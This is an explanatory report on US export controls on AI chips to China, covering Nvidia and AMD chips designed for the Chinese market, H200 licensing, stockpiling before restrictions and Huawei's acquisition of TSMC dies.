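The figure of 220,000 fairly measures how much the H20s added to China's capacity for conventional training, but it badly understates how much they added to its capacity for running models. By memory bandwidth, 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s. Chinese buyers paid around $80,000 per H100-equivalent, far more than an H100 cost elsewhere, so they evidently wanted the memory or had nothing better to buy legally.

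There is no comparable count for the A800 and H800. Allen could cite only Nvidia's disclosed sales to China, which exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023 and were not broken down by chip.

### Gaming cards

Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about 10% over the TPP limit for gaming cards, so the company made the RTX 4090D for China, with 11% fewer processing cores and the same memory. A gamer would barely notice the difference. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 D Full Specs* lists the card at 588.3 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,706. If Nvidia had marketed the card for data centres, its performance density of 7.7 would have put it in the upper tier.

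Nvidia did this again with its next generation of gaming cards, releasing the RTX 5090D V2 in August 2025 for Chinese gamers and 3D animators. AI developers who could not get better chips also bought it. In May 2026, the Chinese government added the card to its list of goods banned at customs, Antena 3 reported.

### AMD and Intel

AMD had less success at first. The MI309, a version of its MI300 accelerator made for China, was still too fast to sell there without a licence, according to TechPowerUp. AMD got another version, the MI308, under the limits and sold it in China until April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for both it and the H20.

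Intel released a cut-down version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator for China in 2023. DigiTimes reported that the October 2023 rule, issued only months after the chip's launch, probably restricted it too.

### The Blackwell versions

Blackwell is Nvidia's chip generation after the H100's. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* drew on a Reuters report to describe two Blackwell products planned for China, the B30A and the RTX 6000D.

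The B30A would have had one processing die instead of the two in Nvidia's B300, and about half the speed and memory. Its rumoured speed of 7,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second gives a TPP of 30,000, over six times the limit and nearly twice the H100's. Nvidia would therefore have needed a licence to sell the B30A to China, although Tom's Hardware wrote that the chip would comply with the export controls.

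Nvidia pressed for permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, but the Trump administration did not agree, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The president approved the older H200 instead. In November 2026 the United States still barred sales of Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

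The RTX 6000D was closer to the earlier pattern. The US government had begun restricting chips by memory bandwidth in April 2025, reportedly from 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the RTX 6000D's reported bandwidth was 1,398.

In March 2026 Reuters reported that Nvidia was also adapting Groq-based chips for sale in China. Groq makes processors for running AI models. Jensen Huang called the story "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026).

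### Compliance or evasion

In a speech on 2 December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day" (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). Nvidia replied that it was "following the government's clear guidelines".

Nvidia has a good legal case. BIS publishes numerical limits so that companies can work out what they may sell, and a company that stays below them has complied with the rules. BIS could have set a lower limit if it wanted to stop sales of a chip with a TPP of 2,368. Raimondo answered that the controls exist to deny China a capability, so a chip that provides it defeats their purpose even if its specifications are under the limits.

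The A800 and H800 fit Raimondo's complaint well, since BIS had meant to hinder the training of large models and these chips trained them nearly as well as the originals. The complaint is harder to apply to the H20. BIS explained in 2023 that it wanted to cover chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quoted it. The H20 was bad at training, so Nvidia had largely done what BIS asked. But training performance was the wrong thing for BIS to target, or at least it became less important within about a year.

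IFP argued that H20 sales might be illegal even under the rules as written. A separate provision forbids supplying many chips, including some below the limits, for a "supercomputer" in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations a second) on 32-bit numbers, or half that on 64-bit numbers. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold and fit easily in that space. It also thought Tencent had probably built such a cluster to train its Hunyuan-Large model, because training on fewer chips would have taken four to nine months.

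This evidence is suggestive but thin. The link between Hunyuan-Large and the H20 rests partly on Tencent's published instructions for fine-tuning the model, and fine-tuning takes much less computing power than the original training. IFP's calculation also uses the H20's speed in TF32, a format that shortens 32-bit numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the threshold would be about 4,500 chips. Still, the US government cited the same supercomputer restrictions when it imposed the licence requirement in April 2025.

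The Economist's *Picking losers* called Raimondo's threat "bombastic", given that BIS had taken a full year to deal with the previous redesign. The A800 had been legal for about a year and the H800 for seven months when the government told Nvidia on 23 October 2023 to stop shipping them at once. Former officials told Allen that the problem had been clear inside the government by December 2022. The H20 then sold for more than a year, and the government did not require a licence for it until sixteen months after Raimondo's speech, under a different president.

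Nvidia took only weeks to respond to each set of limits with a chip that fell just under them. BIS could have responded just as quickly by sending another "is informed" letter, as it had for the A100 and H100.

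## Restricted chips sold to China under licence

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia had few other customers for the chip and warned investors that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and on parts it had promised to buy. Its results for the quarter included a charge of $4.5 billion.

The government changed course within about three months. Wccftech reported that Nvidia applied in July to resume sales and said US officials had assured it of quick approval. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, objected that the H20 had helped the rise of companies such as DeepSeek. In August the administration agreed to the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308.

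It was unclear whether the payment was legal. The 2018 export control law bars the government from charging fees for licence applications, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% payment but had published no regulation requiring it.

There was little to collect, because the Chinese government told companies not to use the H20, citing security concerns. Some analysts saw this as a negotiating tactic to get a better chip, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025, or roughly 4,000 chips at IFP's price of $12,000 each. China had imported nearly 1.5 million before the licence requirement.

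### The H200 decision

The H200 was a compromise after Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked Nvidia's slimmed-down Blackwell chip. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit. The Hindustan Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, backed the sale because they thought it would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead of the United States in AI. President Trump announced the sale on 8 December 2025, days after meeting Huang, and included AMD's comparable MI325X.

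The government's share had risen to 25%, and this time it found a firmer way to collect it, through a tariff. BIS relaxed its policy only for chips exported from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Chinese customers have to travel to the United States for testing and then out again. A presidential proclamation imposes a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the country on their way to foreign customers (Mayer Brown, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* links this arrangement to the ban on licence fees. On its face, the tariff also avoids the constitutional problem, because it taxes imports.

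### What the January 2026 rule allows

The rule that BIS published on 15 January 2026 has two technical limits. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and MI325X as examples without giving their specifications, but the manufacturers' figures put both under the limits:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
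|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD's MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP limit, so BIS evidently set the limit to fit that chip, which left Nvidia's comfortably below it. The B30A, the smaller Blackwell chip, would have been well over the limit.

The specifications are only the start. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter must also certify that:

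- the processing power it sends to China and Macau in the form of that product will be no more than half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product's launch;
- the exports will not delay US customers' orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for them;
- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples from every shipment there and confirm the chips' specifications;
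- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no military user or organisation on the Entity List will have remote access to them;
- the buyer has explained how it screens its customers, and has named any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

An application that fails these tests faces a presumption of denial, as before.

The volume condition rules out any chip made only for China, since half of its US sales would be zero. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports that some researchers put the ceiling for the H200 at just under a million chips. That was more than twice the number of comparable accelerators those researchers expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. AMD's chip has a separate ceiling based on AMD's US sales.

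BIS did not relax its policy for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than in Malaysia, where US officials could inspect the chips more easily.

Another condition applies to companies that rent out computing power, including several of the largest Chinese buyers. They must not transfer the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as Alibaba has often done with its models.

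All these promises are hard to check. Buyers can move chips after import, and shell companies can hide who is using them. Tang and Tran concluded that the conditions would matter less than the ability to audit them inside China, where the United States has little leverage. Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed licence requirements, according to congressional disclosures reported by Reuters and cited in *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (Seattle Chinese Times, 2026). It is unclear whether the two companies' suggestions changed the final terms.

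### What BIS approved

Licensing decisions are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 law to publish the December 2025 to May 2026 records for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Suppliers had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

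Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* gives the exact total of approved chips as 879,868 and lists several buyers. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* adds figures for Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
| Tencent | 150,000 | Half Nvidia, half AMD |
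| Didi | 99,780 | 24,780 from Nvidia, 75,000 from AMD |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Not broken down |
| BYD | 4,000 | Not broken down |
| All others | About 358,000 | Not broken down |

BIS probably capped each customer's purchases from each supplier at 75,000 chips, since that number recurs so often. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

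An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and an MI325X counts as about 1.3 based on its TPP. The published figures include at least 225,000 AMD chips and 250,000 Nvidia chips, so the total approved volume is between 950,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This is more than four times the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s China imported before April 2025, and about 7% of the world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026.

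In six months, BIS approved about six times as many chips as smugglers brought into China in all of 2024, going by the middle estimate of 140,000 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its estimates for that year ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

### What reached China

Deliveries were far smaller. In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese clients it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to Reuters reporting in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). By May about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy H200s, but Nvidia had still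 delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler testified that shipments had begun but were very few.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Its planning and industry ministries had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in December to ask how many H200s they wanted and what they would use them for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips. Tang and Tran cite reports of a "70:30" ratio for such purchases, and of warnings to companies not to buy foreign chips unless they had to.

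In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two people told Reuters, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so American officials could no longer stop these chips. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips in the preceding months. Chinese officials had reportedly indicated in July that they might admit fewer than 200,000 in total.

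Nvidia's accounts give another way to estimate deliveries. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% the quarter before. As Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out, the figure covers all licensed chips of the H100's generation, so H200 sales may have been lower. Assuming an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 of them.

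These numbers are hard to reconcile with the stockpile in Hong Kong. At the same prices, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, several times Nvidia's recorded licensed sales. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the chips, or Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the number. Either way, the H200s that had reached users in mainland China under licence by November probably numbered in the tens of thousands, possibly fewer than the number of chips smuggled in a year.

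Prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted many more. By the end of October a dealer in mainland China was asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker but need no licence, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

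On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and gave no reason. The company was under pressure over its Chinese sales at the time.

### Doubts about the buyers

Mast's committee highlighted the buyers on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. BIS approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks, Outlook India reported.

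The timing weakens this criticism somewhat. As Business Today noted, only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales, so the listed share was then 17%. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew the listing, and restored it in June. The Pentagon's list also does not by itself prohibit exports, unlike the Entity List. Still, BIS approved sales to companies that the Pentagon had already tried to list.

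Some of the smaller buyers are harder to assess. In July Reuters reported that BIS had cleared a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and the server maker Maginfra to buy H200s, and a Kingsoft subsidiary to buy AMD's chips, according to Forkast. The Wire China found that Maginfra registered as a company only in February 2025 and belongs to an asset manager run by the city of Jinan. Maginfra gives its address as an office complex in Jinan where a subsidiary of Inspur, a large server maker, has also listed an address. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military modernisation. The shared address does not prove that Inspur would get the chips, but an inspector would want to know why a new company needed them. Maginfra did have at least one large customer, an arm of the China Development Bank, which it agreed in November 2025 to supply with equipment under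 a 1.1 billion yuan contract.

The committee wrote that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. Nvidia replied that its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for its management school from a local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. The university has been on the US Entity List since 2001, so the purchase raised the question of what happens to chips once they are in China. Reuters found the sale in procurement records, according to Head Topics' *PLA-linked Chinese university buys Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*.

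The university paid 437,350 yuan per chip, or 874,700 yuan in all. That is about $131,000 at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the exchange rate Reuters used for server prices in November. NDTV Profit's *Chinese Military University Is On US Blacklist Since 2001* gives $123,000, which implies a rate of 7.1.

Two chips would not do much for a missile programme, and nobody has shown that they came from a licensed shipment. But in January the university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts with Chinese suppliers, each to rent a server with eight H200s. Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China under licence, so the suppliers must have got these chips some other way. Licensed buyers have to promise BIS that they will keep organisations on the Entity List off their servers, but dealers with smuggled chips have not made that promise.

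### The argument over selling

Trump said he allowed the sales because they would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American companies ahead. Huang, who has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, also wants to keep China's developers dependent on American products. If Chinese engineers write their programs for Nvidia's chips and software, switching to Huawei later will take time and money, and Huawei will have less revenue to spend on catching up.

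This argument depends on China's cooperation, which the United States has not had. According to CNA, Beijing wanted companies to train models on their H200s and preferably run them on Chinese processors. China would then get American chips for training, which its own chips do worst, while Huawei and other Chinese makers kept the larger market. Tang and Tran expected the H200 to be a "temporary bridge" until Chinese factories could make enough chips.

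The effect on Chinese chipmakers also depends on how many chips they can produce. If Huawei can sell every chip its factories make, an imported H200 takes no sale from it and adds to China's computing power. H200 sales would hold Huawei back only if it had unsold chips, or if investors put less money into new factories because they expected American competition.

Moolenaar argued against the sales because, he said, total computing power would remain "the engine of progress" in AI. Press reports had linked the H200 decision to Huawei's improving chips. In a letter to Lutnick, reported in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar replied that Huawei had made those gains with parts it obtained illegally through shell companies. He said its next chip, made entirely in China, would be worse. If he was right, the controls were working,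 and the United States was relaxing them just as Huawei's chips were about to get worse.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, put more weight on military use and asked the Commerce Department to assess the chips' military potential before approving any sales. A medical university of the Chinese air force had already sought eight H200s in August 2025 to train a language model for medicine and biological surveillance, according to a Reuters review of tenders reported in NDTV's *Explained* (2025). Nvidia replies that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use". That is probably true for most weapons research, which makes the military argument weaker than Moolenaar's.

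The government's revenue has been modest so far. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would bring in $600 million. If Nvidia and AMD delivered every approved chip at $25,000 to $30,000 each, the tariff would raise roughly $6 billion.

Many members of Congress from both parties want a say in future sales. Roll Call (2026) reported that, despite White House opposition, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to tighten the licensing of such chips. The bill would give Congress 30 days to block an individual licence. The Senate Armed Services Committee later added it to its version of the annual defence bill.

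## Stockpiles bought before restrictions took effect

Export controls apply to shipments, so a new restriction does not affect chips that have already arrived in China. A Chinese company that bought an A100 in 2021, for example, can still use it without US permission. Buyers who expect a new restriction therefore have good reason to order early.

Buyers can rush to order chips while officials debate a restriction, often for months, and again between the announcement and the date the restriction takes effect. BIS can almost eliminate the wait after an announcement by writing to a chipmaker directly, and it has mostly done so for AI chips. It has been much less successful at keeping its plans secret beforehand.

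Chinese buyers got no grace period when the US restricted the A100 and H100 in August 2022. The licence requirement was "effective immediately", according to an Nvidia filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. A day after that filing, Nvidia announced some exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). It could make the exports it needed to finish developing the H100, support American customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023, and process orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. These exceptions protected Nvidia's own supply chain but did not let it sell either chip to Chinese customers.

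BIS meant to give more notice in October 2023. It announced the new limits on 17 October, and Nvidia (2023) told investors that they would take effect thirty days after publication. On 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the limits already applied to its main data-centre chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) noted that BIS had previously given Nvidia an earlier start date than other companies.

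### High-Flyer's A100s

High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, bought its A100s before there were any export restrictions to anticipate. According to ThePrint, it began operating a cluster of 1,100 in 2020, which cost 200 million yuan, and finished another of about 10,000 in 2021 for 1 billion yuan. The fund used AI for trading, and its co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted to run larger experiments. By mid-2022, only four other companies in China, all big technology firms, had that many A100s, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

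High-Flyer was therefore lucky as well as farsighted. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* credits it with understanding early how much AI would gain from scale. When Liang started DeepSeek in 2023, the company could use a cluster that its Chinese rivals could no longer legally buy.

Ten thousand A100s are equivalent to about 3,150 H100s. Nominally, that is about 1.5 times the computing power of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3, although the A100 cannot do the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that V3's training relied on. The experience of running the cluster probably mattered too. In 2022, High-Flyer's researchers spoke at an Nvidia conference about using the cluster efficiently, and DeepSeek's engineers later did similar work on the H800's slowed chip-to-chip links.

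### The A800 orders of 2023

In the summer of 2023 Chinese companies could still buy the A800, but they doubted it would last. In August Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of orders with Nvidia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Malay Mail (2023). About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, or about $10,000 a chip. The other $4 billion was for processors to be delivered in 2024.

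Data Center Dynamics attributed the orders to fears that the Biden administration would ban the A800 as well. Those fears surely played a part, but the companies were also racing to build chatbots and would have bought many chips anyway. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 100,000 chips the companies ordered because they feared a ban.

The $4 billion of orders was poorly timed. Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023 by the end of October and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the mid-November deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). The government's notice of 23 October ended those early deliveries, and the Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel $5 billion of orders. If spent entirely on A800s at the same price, the $4 billion would have bought 400,000 chips, or about 126,000 H100-equivalents.

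### The H20 rush

Chinese companies started preparing in 2024 for a ban on the H20, months before it came. In the first three months of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion worth of the chips, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*.

Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May if possible. One source valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion, which fits a price of about $12,000 a chip. The $16 billion figure may be higher because it includes other buyers. DeepSeek's sudden popularity had also increased demand, since Tencent began building DeepSeek's model into WeChat in February.

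Only several billion dollars' worth of chips arrived before the US government required a licence in April. The government again imposed the restriction by letter, without a grace period, but an executive at a company that supplies ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei Asia that the customers were calm because "they knew it was coming". Nvidia could not deliver fast enough for them to stockpile more, because factories need months to make a year's supply of chips.

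### High-bandwidth memory

The worst leak of a planned control involved high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei needed foreign HBM for its Ascend accelerators because Chinese factories made hardly any. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the US planned to restrict it. BIS announced the control on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply. IFP put the total warning at nearly six months, though August to the end of December is closer to five.

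Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei stockpiled enough for at least a year of production before the restrictions took effect, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. The think tank criticized the US government for giving warning of the restrictions, which it likened to "attacking without the surprise".

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks of HBM in all. At eight stacks for each Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best chip, this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. That would be about 240,000 a day, and the article also describes Samsung's surge as lasting a quarter, so some of the 7 million may have shipped before the announcement. Samsung had a commercial reason to hurry, because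 it had struggled to sell its HBM to Western makers of AI chips and China was willing to buy.

Some memory also arrived after the deadline, through the exemption for HBM already packaged with a processor. Patel and colleagues reported that suppliers had sent China non-functional chips with HBM attached, presumably so the buyers could remove the memory. They believed this trade had since stopped.

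### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei also built up a large stock of processor dies, but it could not buy them legally because the United States had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. It got them through another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, whose orders TSMC accepted.

The Canadian research firm TechInsights exposed the arrangement in autumn 2024, when it took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, according to Claims Journal (2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips that could be used for AI and were made at 7 nanometres or a more advanced node, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. By April TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more.

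Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million.

Each 910C contains two dies, so 2 million dies would make 1 million chips. CSIS's industry sources say about a quarter of the chips failed during packaging, which leaves 750,000. With a TPP of roughly 12,000 each, these would supply about 570,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s China imported before April 2025. The higher estimate gives about 820,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei put some of the dies into the single-die 910B instead, but the total is about the same.

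China's largest known stockpile of AI computing power came from deceiving a manufacturer about who its customer was, rather than from buying before a deadline, so a longer or shorter grace period would not have affected it.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 by imposing new obligations on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. According to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries often could not tell whether they were making a restricted chip. Customers could lie about a chip's performance, and contracts sometimes prevented a foundry from studying the design. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

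BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any product that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. It now acknowledged that a chip with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

The rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry has to presume that any advanced processor die is a restricted data-centre chip, which needs a licence, unless one of three things is true:

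- BIS trusts the designer;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that it has few enough transistors;
- a packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

Transistor count is a crude measure of a chip, but a foundry and a packaging company can count the transistors without relying on what the customer tells them.

BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 approved packaging companies. Other designers from Taiwan or friendly countries could count as "authorized" if they had no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country and let the foundry report their orders to BIS every quarter. The foundry also has to fill in a questionnaire about each of these designers, covering, for example, whether the designer seems to be overpaying or has given a freight company as the final destination.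 From 13 April 2026, these designers had to apply for full approval, and their temporary status ended 180 days after they applied.

Chinese designers could not join the approved list, because BIS thought they might come under pressure to give false information. They could still have simpler chips made, such as phone processors, if an approved company vouched for the transistor count.

Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it became unclear whether foundries still had to follow the foundry rule. The foundry rule was a separate regulation, but it relied on the worldwide licence requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. Without that requirement, a foundry could presume that a die was restricted and still not need a licence to deliver it to a company in a country such as Singapore.

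Chris McGuire, the former US official, said publicly at the end of May 2026 that the extra checks had lapsed. He also said that the guidance BIS had just issued on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had left the foundry problem unsolved, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). TSMC declined to comment.

McGuire was describing what the law required, and he did not show that TSMC had stopped checking. Stopping would have been reckless, since TSMC faced a possible billion-dollar penalty and knowingly supplying Huawei was illegal anyway. But there were signs that front companies were still getting orders through. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was using shell companies to have network switches made at TSMC, and that it had also got its data-centre CPU made there. Neither product is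 an AI accelerator, but making them at TSMC frees capacity in Chinese factories for Ascend dies.

The November 2026 rule settled most of the legal question. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption for foundries and gave designers fewer ways to overcome it if they are in places where advanced chips need a licence. Those places now include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as well as China. The location of a designer's ultimate parent can also matter, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This should make it harder to place orders through a Singaporean front company, which was a concern because two of the 16 companies BIS put on the Entity List alongside the original foundry rule were in Singapore.

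### How a stockpile ages

An A800 has a TPP of 4,992 and an H100 has 15,832, so the 100,000 A800s ordered for 2023 supply about 31,500 H100-equivalents:

100,000 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 31,500

Suppose this was exactly what a leading AI developer needed at the end of 2023, and that its needs have since doubled every seven months, as the world's stock of AI chips has.

| End of | Developer's needs (H100-equivalents) | Share covered by 100,000 A800s |
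|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 31,500 | 100% |
| July 2024 | 63,000 | 50% |
| February 2025 | 126,000 | 25% |
| September 2025 | 252,000 | 12.5% |
| April 2026 | 504,000 | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | 1,008,000 | 3.1% |

An owner of 100,000 A800s would have needed 3.2 million by November 2026 to keep up with the growth of the world's total stock. Leading developers' computing power may have grown faster than that. If it grew 4.6 times a year, the rate for AI computing that CSIS cited in early 2025, the owner's share would have fallen to just over 1%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, Nvidia makes the equivalent of 100,000 A800s about every 12 hours.

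Older chips also cost more to run. By Nvidia's specifications, A100-type chips such as the A800 draw up to 400 watts each and an H100 draws up to 700, so A800s use about 80% more electricity than H100s for the same peak arithmetic. Stockpiles also can't include chips released after they were bought. No Chinese company could have bought a B200 in 2023, for example, and one B200 does as much arithmetic as seven A800s.

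The stockpiled chips remain useful, however. CSIS also cited an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training a model as good as those of late 2023 would take about a twenty-fifth as much computing power by November 2026. American developers benefit from the same improvements, so the old chips do little to help their owners catch up. But the chips are adequate for an owner that needs a good model rather than the best one, such as a military laboratory.

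Buying early helped Chinese developers most in the first two or three years. DeepSeek started with High-Flyer's A100s and trained its V3 model on H800s bought before October 2023. CSIS attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the year in which the A800 and H800 could still be legally sold to China. In 2025 Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that many large Chinese models still depended on H100s and H800s bought earlier, and that running out of these chips could seriously hinder training new models.

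The components gave Huawei time to wait for Chinese suppliers. TSMC's dies kept Ascend production going through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, learned to make more of its own. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025. Chinese memory makers, however, were not ready in time. Epoch AI estimates that the leftover Samsung memory and the HBM smuggled in during 2025 would be enough for about 430,000 more 910Cs, and it expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

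## Purchases through subsidiaries and companies set up abroad

A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia to buy restricted chips and run them in a data centre there. The 2022 controls did not stop this, because they applied to chips going to China. Since November 2023 a sale to such a subsidiary has needed a licence, but for a year from May 2025 it was unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still enforcing that requirement.

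Two tests determine whether a licence is needed because of who the foreign buyer is. The first is whether the buyer is named on the Entity List, and the second, the headquarters test, is based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of owners) has its head office.

### The Entity List and Inspur

The Entity List covers only the companies that BIS names, so BIS has to list subsidiaries one by one. In March 2023, for example, it listed three units of the Chinese genetics group BGI separately, one of them in Hong Kong, according to the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023).

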